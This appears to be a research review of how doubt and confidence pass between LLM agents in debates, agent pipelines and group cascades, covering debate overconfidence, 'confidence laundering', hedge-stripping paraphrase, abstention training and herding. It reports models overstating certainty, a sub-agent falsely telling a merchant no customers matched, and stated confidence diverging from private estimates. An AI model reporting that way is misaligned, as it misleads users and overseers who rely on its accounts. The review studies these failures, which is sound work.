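Both doubt and confidence can spread. Models usually state more confidence as a debate goes on, even when their answers are wrong, but a model's stated confidence falls sharply when it reads only peers that say they are unsure. Rises are far more common in practice because most models start out confident and most prompts require an answer, so the agents express little doubt for others to pick up. Nearly all the experiments below measure stated confidence or changed answers, not abstentions.

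### Opponents who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates among ten models available in early 2025. They assigned each model a side on a policy motion, such as whether the G20 countries should share a single carbon market. Each model wrote an opening speech before seeing its opponent's, then a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, it placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. The average bet rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the closing speech.

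Exactly one side wins a debate, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. If both bet 75%, the total is 150%, and at least one bet is too high by 25 points or more. This holds whoever wins, which is useful because the researchers had no reliable verdicts. Their six AI judges were unanimous on only 38% of the debates.

The paper calls such pairs of bets logically impossible, which is slightly too strong for a single debate. Each model bet after reading its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so two sensible debaters could each have some reason to bet above 50%. Over many debates, however, well-calibrated bets must average 50%, because half of all debaters win. The closing bets were about 33 points too high on average.

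Prasad and Nguyen ran three more versions, each with 60 debates between copies of the same model. In all three, they told the model in the prompt that its opponent was an equally competent copy of itself.

| Version | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
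| Copies told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies that also bet publicly | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Stating the 50% chance removed the initial overconfidence on average, but the bets still rose by seven points, nearly all of it between the opening speech and the rebuttal. The opening bets averaged 50.0% but differed between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash bet 36% on average and GPT-4o-mini 57%, while o3-mini bet exactly 50% every time.

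The paper is inconsistent about whether the version with public bets included the 50% figure. The main text implies that it didn't, but the prompt printed in the appendix includes it. If the appendix is right, the figure had little effect once opponents could see the bets.

In these experiments, each debater became more confident that it would win, though only one could, and seeing the opponent's bets made almost no difference to the rise. Confidence did not spread from one debater to the other. If it had, a model would have raised its estimate of its opponent's chances and lowered its own.

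The speech instructions may explain part of the rise. The rebuttal had to include a section on why the model's side prevailed, and the closing speech had to explain why any points it had lost did not undermine its case. Each model therefore placed its later bets just after arguing that it was winning. When the researchers told models to also consider why the opponent could win, the average bet rose by only 3 points, from 67% to 70%. Telling a model that its opponent was highly skilled, when the opponent was really a copy of the model, reduced the rise to 6.7 points.

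The change in bets also varied by model. In debates between different models, Gemma 3 27B's average bet rose from 67.5% to 88.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 65.4% to 64.0%.

### Debates in which agents look for a right answer

Confidence also rises when agents can change sides and are supposed to find the right answer together, as in most multi-agent systems. Their confidence is then a judgement that an answer is true, rather than a bet on winning an assigned side. Pitre and colleagues recorded the confidence agents reported in each round, which peers could see from the second round on. The first-round figures below are calculated from the published rises and final values.

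| How the debate ended | First-round confidence | Final confidence | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.6 | 93.1 | 5.5 |
| Wrong | 78.9 | 89.3 | 10.5 |

Agents in debates that ended with the wrong answer began 8.7 points less confident than agents in debates that ended with the right answer, which could have served as a warning. By the final round, the gap had shrunk to 3.8 points. Only 46% of the debates that went beyond one round ended with the right answer, so a final confidence of around 90 was far too high.

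Confidence rose more in wrong debates than in right ones, but it also started further from 100. It closed about 50% of the gap to 100 in wrong debates and 45% in right ones. The simplest reading is that debate closed a similar proportion of the gap in both cases, so the larger rise doesn't necessarily mean that agents gain confidence more readily when they are wrong.

Unlike Pitre and colleagues' study, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) includes a control in which agents revise their answers alone. In that control, Qwen agents on hard exam questions were 4.2 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. After debate, the gap was 1.4 points. For Llama agents on hard arithmetic problems, the gap was 9.3 points after revising alone and 7.4 after debate. Agents were badly overconfident under both procedures, and even without debate their confidence only weakly distinguished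 right answers from wrong ones. In the most extreme case, Ministral agents reported an average confidence of 98.1 after debating arithmetic problems and were right 14.4% of the time.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), in which agents debate whether source texts support claims, reports slightly better results. Before debate, a randomly chosen right answer carried more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 53.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After debate, this rose to 60.6%. However, agents' confidence after debate correlated much more strongly with their earlier confidence (0.69) than with being right (0.10). Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, less often than those given with 60–70% confidence.

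Some of the rise in confidence can be justified. Vamosi and Forkert (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect in *CRAwDAD*. One model answered, and the other looked for flaws in its reasoning. If they disagreed, they exchanged up to two more replies, and either could change its answer. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1, so the models had some reason to be surer of their final answers.

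A model's confidence usually rose considerably when it accepted its opponent's answer, and did not fall when it defended its own against criticism. If the second model agreed with the first straight away, it was very confident even when the first had not been, so the first model's doubt did not carry over. These results may partly reflect the prompt, which told the first speaker to be more self-confident because the models in early trials had tended to doubt their answers and take a long time. Neither model ever reported confidence below 60%.

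Researchers disagree about whether an agent becomes more or less confident when it gives in. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, agents' confidence rose after they changed their answers, by 10.6 points in debates that ended with the right answer and 7.4 points in those that ended with a wrong one. According to *DREAM* (2026), a paper on a debate system for questions about images, an agent becomes less confident when it is pressed into abandoning an answer it based on the image. The system therefore returns to an agent's most confident earlier answer if the agent's uncertainty passes a threshold late in the debate.

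One possible explanation is that a persuasive argument gives an agent reasons to believe its new answer, while pressure alone does not. Nobody has tested this by varying the argument and the pressure separately.

### When every peer is unsure

Few debates contain enough expressed doubt to show whether it spreads, so experimenters have to script the doubt. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four small open-weight models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model first chose an answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 10. It then read messages from six simulated peers and answered again.

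In one part of the study, zero, two, four or all six peers committed to an answer, split evenly between the right answer and a wrong one. The others wrote a message such as "I cannot decide." The table shows how often each model changed its answer and how far average confidence moved.

| Peers that committed | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | All models | Average change in confidence |
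|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4% | 44.3% | 9.1% | 44.0% | 25.3% | −2.93 |
| 2 | 30.1% | 40.9% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 31.2% | −0.90 |
| 4 | 30.0% | 51.4% | 10.9% | 37.3% | 31.5% | −0.54 |
| 6 | 31.4% | 60.2% | 13.2% | 39.4% | 34.9% | −0.33 |

When no peer committed to an answer, models' confidence fell the most and their answers changed the least. A model that started at 9, which the prompt defined as "very confident with minimal doubt", would end near 6. On that scale, 5 means the answer could easily be wrong and 7 means the model is fairly confident.

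This combination makes sense, because an unsure peer gives a model a reason to doubt its answer but no other answer to adopt. The pattern did not hold for every model. Qwen rarely changed its answer until some peers committed to one, while Llama changed slightly more often when all six peers were unsure than when all six had committed. Mistral and Llama each changed about 44% of their answers when no peer had given an answer, so they could not have been copying. The published confidence figures combine all four models, so one or two may account for most of the fall in confidence.

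The study has no control condition without peers, so some of the changes may come from asking the models twice. But the models answered twice in every condition, so that can't explain why confidence fell by 2.93 in one and 0.33 in another.

A peer's "I don't know" can be a good reason to lower confidence. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and a peer abstains on 20% of the questions the model gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. The odds that the model is right start at 4 to 1. The peer's abstention multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, which gives 1.6 to 1, or 62%. The model should still answer if the penalty for a mistake, *L*, is 1, but should now abstain if *L* is 3.

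The simulated peers expressed doubt regardless of how hard the question was, so their messages contained no information about its difficulty. The models could not detect this, and the experiment can't show whether a fall of 2.93 points was too large.

The experiment also can't show whether doubt turns answers into abstentions. The prompt told models to choose the single best option, so even a model that had lost confidence had to pick one. The low rate of changed answers therefore doesn't mean the models would have kept their answers if "I don't know" had been available. The peers gave no reasons, and a peer that explained why a question can't be answered might have had more effect than one that only said it was unsure.

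### Debates that change almost nothing

Some debates seem to spread neither doubt nor confidence. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three recent models discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Some groups consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, others of three GPT-5.6 models, and others of Terra with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The models first answered alone, and at their last turn in the discussion they still held that answer in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, depending on the group's type and size.

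The models' messages to each other varied far more. Qian told the models at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. They reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 71–96% of friendly replies but only 10–19% of hostile ones. In another test, Qian secretly told one model to oppose its partner's main conclusion. The partner then changed its choice 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% when the discussion ran naturally.

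These results suggest that a doubtful or hostile message is not good evidence that a model has changed position. They don't contradict the rises in confidence described above, because a model can keep its choice while becoming more or less sure of it. The questions also had no right answer, and the models largely agreed from the start. Even with no instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with 65–92% of the messages they answered. By contrast, Hao and colleagues chose questions on which copies of a model disagreed, and found many changes.

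Qian also measured the probabilities the two open-weight models assigned to their choices. Once a model had taken part, the probability of its current choice averaged above 90% and hardly moved afterwards. After a peer disagreed, that probability rose by 3.0 points for Qwen and fell by 1.3 for Inkling.

The large change came earlier. When Qwen's prompt contained only the question, it gave its eventual choice a probability of 45.9%. At the next measurement, after it had stated an answer, the probability was 93.0%. Inkling's rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes these increases to the models having stated an answer, although by then the prompt also included a peer's contribution. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that Gemma became more confident in its earlier answer when shown that answer again with no new information. If stating an answer has this effect, a debate that makes every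 model choose an option in the first round may remove much of the models' doubt before any peer has replied.

Qwen endorsed its reasoning less strongly after a peer disagreed, but it kept its conclusion. Qian asked each model how strongly it endorsed its own earlier explanation, once after a peer's argument and once after neutral filler of similar length. When the peer had disagreed, Qwen's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons, while Inkling's stayed at "completely agree" in 44 of 52.

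### Is there an asymmetry?

Adversarial debates can't show whether doubt spreads. Confidence escalates in them, but the models argue for assigned sides, and none expresses any doubt for an opponent to adopt. So the escalation would look the same whether doubt spreads easily or not at all.

Qu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison for cooperative settings. When all six peers were unsure, replacing two with committed peers raised confidence by 2.03 points, which offset most of the effect of the widespread doubt even though the committed peers contradicted each other. When all six were committed, replacing two with unsure peers lowered confidence by only 0.21 points. In these small models, doubt therefore spread mainly when every peer expressed it.

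This asymmetry is in how the models responded to a minority, and it doesn't mean that confidence has more influence than doubt overall. Average confidence fell in all four conditions, even when every peer had committed to an answer. The peers that committed were split between answers, so the experiment doesn't compare unanimous doubt with unanimous agreement. It also never varied a peer's stated confidence while holding its answer fixed.

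Ordinary debates contain little doubt to begin with. Before debating, Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents reported an average confidence of 99% on exam questions. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams in *The Cost of Consensus*, every agent reported exactly the same confidence. An agent that reports the same high number as everyone else can't pass on any doubts it has.

### Does a stated number reflect what the model believes?

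Only loosely. Hao and colleagues compared the confidence that GPT-4o stated before debate with the probability it assigned to its answer.

| First answer | Number of answers | Stated confidence | Probability assigned to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 18,406 | 99.5% | 91.7% |
| Wrong | 6,094 | 97.2% | 87.1% |

The model was right 75% of the time, so both measures were too high, but the stated figure was further off. The assigned probability does not directly measure belief either. To match Gemma's probabilities to its accuracy, Kumaran and colleagues had to divide the underlying scores by 3.3, which turns a raw 99% on a two-option question into about 80%. Qian describes such readings as responses to a particular prompt, not lasting beliefs.

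A model may also state a number that differs from the estimate in its private reasoning. Prasad and Nguyen asked their debaters to explain each bet privately, and 40–50% of the explanations contained a figure. In those explanations, the figure differed from the bet 9.4% of the time when different models debated, and 20.4% of the time when copies of the same model debated with public bets. Most figures did match, but a match shows only that the model was consistent, since the same bias could have produced both numbers.

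For the same reason, the fall of 2.93 points could mean that the models rated their answers as less likely to be right, or that they matched the hesitant tone of the messages they had just read. A calibration check could help separate these explanations if the peers expressed more doubt on harder questions. A model that used the doubts as evidence would then lower its confidence more on the questions it got wrong.

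Training might make confidence scores more useful. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) rewards agents for stating confidence that matches their accuracy. It also trains them to use other agents' scores, because agents may ignore even a well-calibrated score or react to it wrongly.

Even if a peer's doubt really lowers a model's confidence, the model might not become more likely to say "I don't know". Wang and colleagues found that models often answer even when their stated confidence is far below the threshold for answering.

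## How is doubt lost when one agent passes its work to another?

Doubt is usually lost because an agent passes on only its decision, such as a search query, a figure or an answer, and leaves out how close the decision was. Models in a debate read one another's replies and can object to them. In a pipeline, each agent builds on the previous agent's output without debating it, and may not know that the earlier decision was in doubt.

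### A near-tie that becomes firm advice

Suppose a hotel chain asks three agents whether to build in a small town, where a hotel would be profitable only if at least 1.8 million people visit each year. A search agent finds a count of 2.1 million from the tourist board and one of 1.4 million from a university survey. It gives the tourist board's count a 52% chance of being right and the survey's 48%, so it passes only the 2.1 million figure to an extraction agent, which enters it in a table under "visitors per year". An advising agent reads the table and recommends building.

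The recommendation has a 52% chance of being right. When the penalty for a mistake, *L*, is 1, that is barely enough to justify giving it. When *L* = 3, the threshold is 75% and a recommendation has an expected score of −0.92, so the advising agent should reply that it doesn't know. But the advising agent can't work this out, because it would have received the same table if the search agent had been 95% sure.

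The doubt disappeared because the table had no column for it. No agent gave in to pressure or grew more confident over several rounds, as models often do in debates.

### Why the receiver can't see the doubt

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that this is a general weakness of multi-agent systems. They use "confidence laundering" to describe cases where an agent turns a shaky decision into a well-formed output, such as a valid search query or a completed data field, and later agents trust it more than they should.

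Their formal argument uses an agent that must choose one of three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. The entropy is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, which is almost the maximum for three options. The agent sends the same query in both cases, so a receiver that relies on the query alone must make the same estimate of uncertainty in both.

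This conclusion follows from the set-up, but it applies only to a receiver that has no other information. An advising agent that could search for itself might find the university survey. *Lost in Communication* found that receivers mostly don't recover the sender's doubt in practice. In its experiment, one agent relayed another's reply, and the researchers applied four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents. Across three open-weight models, the two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content was fixed.

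Shi and colleagues also compared receiving models with and without a signal of the sender's uncertainty. The signal reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. The paper gives little detail about the tasks or how they measured overconfidence, so this result is weaker evidence than their experiment on different kinds of signal, described below.

They also take the broader position that the remedy lies in changing what agents send, not only in improving the estimates at each step. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026), an earlier position paper, goes further and blames the architecture however good the models are. That is right for a rigid format, since even a perfectly calibrated agent can't report 52% in a field that accepts only a number of visitors. It is less convincing for free text, where a better model could mention the second count.

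### Doubt also fades in written messages

Models often remove expressions of doubt when they rewrite a message. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model judged whether each new version expressed more or less certainty than the original. Its judgements matched the consensus of human readers better than the average individual reader's did.

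When paraphrasing a sentence, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise its certainty as to lower it. For example, one paraphrase turned a possible sign of lung disease into a definite one. On radiology sentences, the effect grew with each round of paraphrasing, and a Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. On scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. Changing the prompt reduced these distortions but didn't eliminate them.

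*Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models pass a text along a chain. The texts shrank from 195 words to about 50. Names and places tended to survive, while hedges and qualifiers quickly disappeared. In the hotel example, a few summaries could easily reduce "2.1 million, though a university survey found 1.4 million" to "2.1 million", even without a table that left no room for the doubt.

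### What could carry the doubt

Shi and colleagues compared three things an agent could attach to its answer: a number, a written explanation, or some of the model's internal activations from when it produced the answer. They tested these with Qwen-1.5B, a small model that searched the web to answer questions from HotpotQA. The model answered each question 20 times, and they labelled it uncertain when its answers varied widely in meaning. They then tested how well a classifier could predict this label from what the model passed on.

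The first column of results below is the chance that the classifier ranked a random uncertain case above a random stable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the classifier received | Ranking score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a number | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and internal states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

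The ranking score is a better guide than accuracy. By a strict definition, the model was uncertain on about 79% of the questions, so if the test had a similar mix, a classifier that always guessed "uncertain" would have matched or beaten the first three accuracy figures. Question difficulty didn't help predict uncertainty, as the model was uncertain on 78% of the easy questions and 77% of the hard ones.

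Internal states clearly contained information about uncertainty that the answer did not. But the experiment doesn't show that a single number can't convey this information. The classifier only had to predict a yes-or-no label, and its prediction can be expressed as one number. If the sender computed that number and passed it on, the receiver would do just as well on this test. The score that the researchers used may have been a poor one. The label also measures whether the model's answers varied, not whether they were wrong. And the receiver was a classifier rather than an agent that had to decide what to do next.

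*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, tests the carriers on a task where the receiver has to give an answer. One agent forms a judgement from evidence that only it can see. The receiver gets the handoff and then new evidence, such as another agent's working, and can revise the answer. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often the answers were right with Qwen3-8B as the underlying model.

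| What the first agent passed on | BoolQ (yes or no) | StrategyQA | MMLU mathematics | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's own answers | 70.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 47.9% |
| Probabilities of the possible answers | 78.1% | 66.7% | 89.8% | 47.3% |
| Written summary of its evidence | 82.5% | 73.3% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
| Probabilities and internal states | 84.0% | 75.2% | 91.4% | 51.4% |

Across the four sets, internal states added 203 right answers, a written summary 168 and probabilities alone 77. Some of each gain came from the new evidence. Internal states beat a short summary by only 0.6 to 1.9 points. The system's scores in the main experiment have 95% margins of about 2 to 4 points, so chance could explain the lead on any one set, though it appears on all four. The receiver's design also mattered. On BoolQ, a different receiver reached 81.9% without any internal states from the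 first agent.

One recorded case shows how passing on alternative answers helps. On a statistics question, the first agent gave option D a 92% probability and option B, the correct answer, 5%. Because the handoff included B, the receiver could raise its probability to 77% after reading a derivation, and to 87% after another agent had checked the derivation. The researchers picked this case afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen.

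Each way of conveying doubt has drawbacks. A number is short and works between any two models, but the survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that it may become separated from the claim it describes. In the hotel example, the advising agent would learn from "52%" that the figure is uncertain, but not that the alternative is 1.4 million, which would reverse the advice.

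The confidence number an agent passes on also has to be accurate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Even perfectly calibrated numbers for each step aren't enough to work out how reliable the whole run is. If three agents in a row are each right 80% of the time, all three are right 51% of the time when their errors are independent, but 80% when they fail on the same cases.

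A written explanation of the doubt can name the alternative and suggest what to check, and people can read it. But it takes up space, and later agents may leave out the doubt when they summarise the explanation.

Internal states preserve the most in these tests, but only developers with access to a model's internals can use them, and they generally have to refit the system for each new model. Using internal states can reduce the amount of text needed. On BoolQ, *LProp* used 578 tokens (units of text) per question, while a method in which the agent writes down its confidence and reasons and reflects on them used 4,733. These counts leave out some of the computing and storage that internal states need. People also can't read internal states directly, and according to *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, researchers still poorly understand what information passes between agents this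 way.

### An agent that explains why it can't answer

An agent can also withhold its output and explain why. In *EARS*, researchers at Shopify tested this on the company's assistant for online merchants. A coordinating agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives each request and passes it to a specialised sub-agent, based on the smaller Qwen3-32B. One sub-agent builds customer lists, and another reports on a shop's performance.

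One merchant asked for "male customers between 30 and 50 years old". The system has no filters for gender or age, but the sub-agent searched for customers with the tags "male" and "30-50 years old" anyway. It found none, and the assistant falsely told the merchant that there were no such customers.

The researchers trained the sub-agents to return a label and a short reason in such cases. The label helps the coordinating agent to choose its next step:

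| Label | Meaning | What the coordinating agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | The request could mean several things | Ask the user which one |
| Insufficient input | The request is clear but a detail is missing | Ask for the detail |
| Missing capability | The sub-agent can't do this | Explain the limit and suggest alternatives |
| Misrouting | The request belongs with another sub-agent | Send it there |

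Given the same request, the trained sub-agent replied that gender and age filters were unavailable. The assistant explained this and offered to select customers by purchases or location.

To create the training data, annotators first labelled 1,202 requests, about half of which the sub-agents could not handle. The researchers used these labelled requests to refine the instructions for four AI judges, which then labelled real interactions. An interaction became an example of abstention only if all four judges chose the same label. The final training set had 12,767 requests that the sub-agents could fulfil and 1,086 on which they should abstain, so they would learn to do both.

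On 4,000 test requests, the share of correct sub-agent outputs rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Listing the four labels in the prompt, without training, raised it only to 70.5%. The improvement came almost entirely from the sub-agent that builds customer lists, where about 24% of requests called for abstention. Less than 2% of the other sub-agent's requests did, and its results barely changed.

An AI judge scored most of this test, but human experts also assessed the whole assistant on 2,000 real requests. They rated 84% of its responses as successful, up from 71.5%. When a sub-agent abstained, it was right to do so 93% of the time, but it abstained on only 70% of the requests where it should have.

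The results make a good case for letting sub-agents abstain, but they don't show how much the explanation helps, because the researchers never compared an explained abstention with a bare "I can't answer". Most of the published examples also involve requests that a sub-agent can't understand or carry out, rather than facts it is unsure about. The search agent in the hotel example understood its task and had an answer, so this training might not have made it mention the second count.

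### Would more doubt stop the work?

One objection to passing on every doubt is that agents have so many that they would overwhelm the receiver or halt the work. The Shopify results suggest that needless stops can be rare, since only about 7 in 100 abstentions were mistaken. But those sub-agents reported only doubts serious enough to stop them.

In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of messages more directly. Their sub-agents can pause during a task and send the coordinating agent their progress and doubts, the change they request, and the evidence for it. The coordinating agent can then revise the task or supply another tool, and the sub-agent resumes where it stopped.

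The researchers compared this system with two others in which the coordinating agent steps in only after a sub-agent has finished. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that need web tools, messages made up about 35% of the system's cost, but its total cost was still 11% lower than the cheaper alternative's. On GAIA2, where circumstances change during the task, messages made up 9% of the cost and the total was 36% lower. The system also had a higher success rate on both sets of tasks. The messages saved more than they cost because sub-agents wasted less effort on tasks they could not complete as assigned.

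When the researchers replaced the sub-agents' own requests with a check every 5, 10 or 20 steps, frequent checks helped on tasks whose requirements changed, but could interrupt the work and lower overall success. When they removed one part of the message at a time, leaving out the evidence did the most harm. Warnings can therefore be a problem when the receiver has no way to judge them.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the prompt encouraged sub-agents to pause only for obstacles they could not resolve themselves. None of these studies tested agents that report every doubt. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) offers a way to avoid crowding the messages by using a separate layer to estimate how likely each agent's output is to be wrong, taking into account the outputs it was based on. The system can monitor these estimates as it runs without making any agent read them all.

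A sensible rule is to pass on a doubt if it could change what the receiver does. The hotel chain needs to hear about the survey's count of 1.4 million because it falls below the 1.8 million needed to break even. If the survey had found 1.9 million, the advice would be the same whichever count was right. But the search agent can apply this rule only if it knows the break-even figure. Otherwise, it should pass on both counts and let the advising agent decide whether the difference matters.

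## How does a group settle on an answer its members doubted?

A group can settle on an answer that most of its members doubt if each member sees what the others chose but not how unsure they were. In a large group this loss of doubt compounds, because each doubtful answer gives the next agent a reason to repeat it. The experiments below measure recommendations, acceptance of a claim, sharing of posts or forced choices, and none allows "I don't know" as a final answer.

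### When ignoring your own evidence is rational

The economist Abhijit Banerjee described such cascades in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper. In the basic model, which Arghal and colleagues restate and extend, agents choose one after another. Each agent has a private signal, evidence that only it can see. It also sees every earlier choice, but not the signals behind those choices.

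Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Each agent checks a different source that is right 70% of the time. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an agent follows its own source.

| Agent | Its source says | Chance of Yes before checking | Chance of Yes after checking | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 50% | 70% | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | 70% | 84% | Yes |
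| 3 | No | 84% | 70% | Yes |
| 4 | No | 84% | 70% | Yes |
| 5 | No | 84% | 70% | Yes |

The first two answers reveal which answer each agent's source supported, since agent 2 would have answered No if its source had supported No. Agent 3 would have answered Yes whichever answer its source supported, so its answer reveals nothing about its source. Agent 4 therefore faces the same choice as agent 3, and so does every agent after it. In general, a rational agent ignores its own source once the earlier answers make one option more likely to be correct than its source is.

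All the agents answer Yes, even though three of their five sources support No and the five together imply only a 30% chance of Yes. Each agent reasoned correctly from the information it had.

In this example, a cascade starts as soon as one answer leads by two signals. The group ends up in a wrong cascade about 16% of the time, however many agents join. If 25 agents answered before seeing one another's choices, a majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time. Language models' errors overlap, so a vote among them would gain less. A cascade is also easy to break because it rests on little evidence. An agent whose source is right 90% of the time would follow that source and could end the cascade.

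### What changes if agents can visibly abstain?

The 1992 model forces every agent to choose. Suppose instead that an agent may abstain, and that a wrong answer carries the penalty *L*.

When *L* = 1, little changes. An agent abstains only if its evidence is evenly balanced, as agent 2's would be if its source had said No. The abstention then reveals the same thing as a No would. Agents 3, 4 and 5 are still 70% sure of Yes and still answer.

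When *L* = 3, the answer threshold is 75%. Agent 1 is only 70% sure, so it abstains whatever answer its source gives. Agent 2 therefore learns nothing from the abstention and abstains for the same reason, as does every later agent. In this cascade of abstentions, a group of 25 agents would never answer, even though their sources combined could give the right answer 98% of the time.

This changes if agents that abstain also state which way they lean, as in "I don't know, but probably Yes". With the same five sources:

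- Agent 1 abstains, leaning towards Yes.
- Agent 2 is 84% sure and answers Yes.
- Agent 3 is 70% sure and abstains, which reveals that its source said No.
- Agent 4 is at 50% and abstains.
- Agent 5 gives No a 70% chance and abstains, leaning towards No.

A sixth agent can now work out that Yes has a 30% chance, which is what the five sources support. A cascade needs a lead of three signals instead of two, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 16% to 7%.

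If the procedure hid abstentions, no agent would ever be more than 70% sure, so all of them would abstain, as they did when abstentions revealed no leaning. Abstentions therefore help the group only if later agents can see the leanings that come with them and treat those leanings as evidence. The agents must also apply the threshold, and Wang and colleagues found that models often fail to do this.

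### Counts that leave out refusals

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, studied groups whose members could see how often others had said yes but not how often they had said no. The design follows Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown bands. Here the agents chose among 48 newly generated songs, which they knew only by title and lyrics:

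1. An agent sees all 48 titles and picks four.
2. It reads the lyrics of those four songs and decides whether to recommend each one.
3. Each recommendation adds one to the song's count, which the next agent sees both when picking titles and when judging lyrics.

A song with many recommendations attracts more readers, who can then recommend it, so an early lead tends to grow. An agent that declines to recommend a song leaves its count unchanged, so a count of 20 could mean that 20 agents read the song and all liked it, or that 200 read it and 180 did not.

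The researchers tested 13 models, each in its own groups. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents saw no counts, as a baseline for what the model recommends independently. Eight groups of 720 agents saw the counts beside titles in random order, and another eight saw the titles sorted by count.

With every model, groups that saw counts differed significantly from the baseline. The researchers measured the difference as Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is a song's share of recommendations in the group and *q* is its share in the baseline. The measure is zero when the shares match. The models' average was about nine times the human figure from Music Lab when titles were in random order, and four times when they were sorted.

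The outcomes also became hard to predict. Two random halves of the baseline group recommended nearly the same songs, but groups that saw counts often favoured different songs from one another, even with the same model and catalogue. In all 13 models, with sorted titles, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its baseline appeal did.

The researchers tested whether groups corrected themselves by comparing each group's recommendations with the baseline in the first and second halves of the run. Human choices moved closer to the baseline in 15 of 16 groups. The models' choices moved closer in some groups and further away in others, and the average change was near zero when titles were sorted. Songs with more baseline appeal still tended to get more recommendations, so the models' choices did not become arbitrary. The model groups might have corrected themselves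 in longer runs.

More capable models herded less. Models without reasoning training deviated from the baseline two to three times as much as reasoning models, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when titles were sorted. But a group that herded less did not necessarily correct itself.

The comparison with people is loose, because people listened to the songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics and recommended songs. Limiting each agent to four songs also contributed to the herding, which weakened when agents could pick 12. A more important limitation for studying doubt is that a song recommendation has no right answer, so the experiment shows that visible counts lead groups away from what their members would have chosen alone, but not that they make groups wrong.

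### How many endorsements does it take?

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Tathagata Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how an agent's chance of accepting a claim rises with the number of peers that endorse it. They gave a small model a forecast, such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast, and recorded the probability that it would reply ADOPT rather than DECLINE.

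The curve was S-shaped. A few endorsements had little effect, then the probability rose steeply and levelled off. The adoption threshold is the number of endorsing peers at which the probability reaches 50%. Less plausible claims had higher thresholds:

| Claim | Temperature forecast, Mistral-7B | Commute forecast, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible (22°C, 35 minutes) | 2.1 peers | 3.3 peers |
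| Borderline (35°C, 3 hours) | 5.2 peers | 3.6 peers |
| Implausible (45°C, 6 hours) | 9.9 peers | 7.1 peers |

The number of endorsements Qwen needed also depended on who the peers were. It needed three from professional meteorologists to accept a plausible temperature, but 9.4 from people known for spreading rumours.

These thresholds come from the standard prompt, in which the model plays a reasonable person who tends to accept a claim once enough trusted peers do, unless it is clearly false. When told to play a sceptical person instead, Qwen never adopted the claim, however many peers endorsed it.

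The prompt also said that the peers who had not endorsed the claim "have not weighed in". In the group simulations that used these curves, an agent's neighbours could not tell whether it had declined the claim or never considered it. A simple test of whether visible abstentions slow a cascade would be to change this phrase to say that the peers had considered the claim and did not know.

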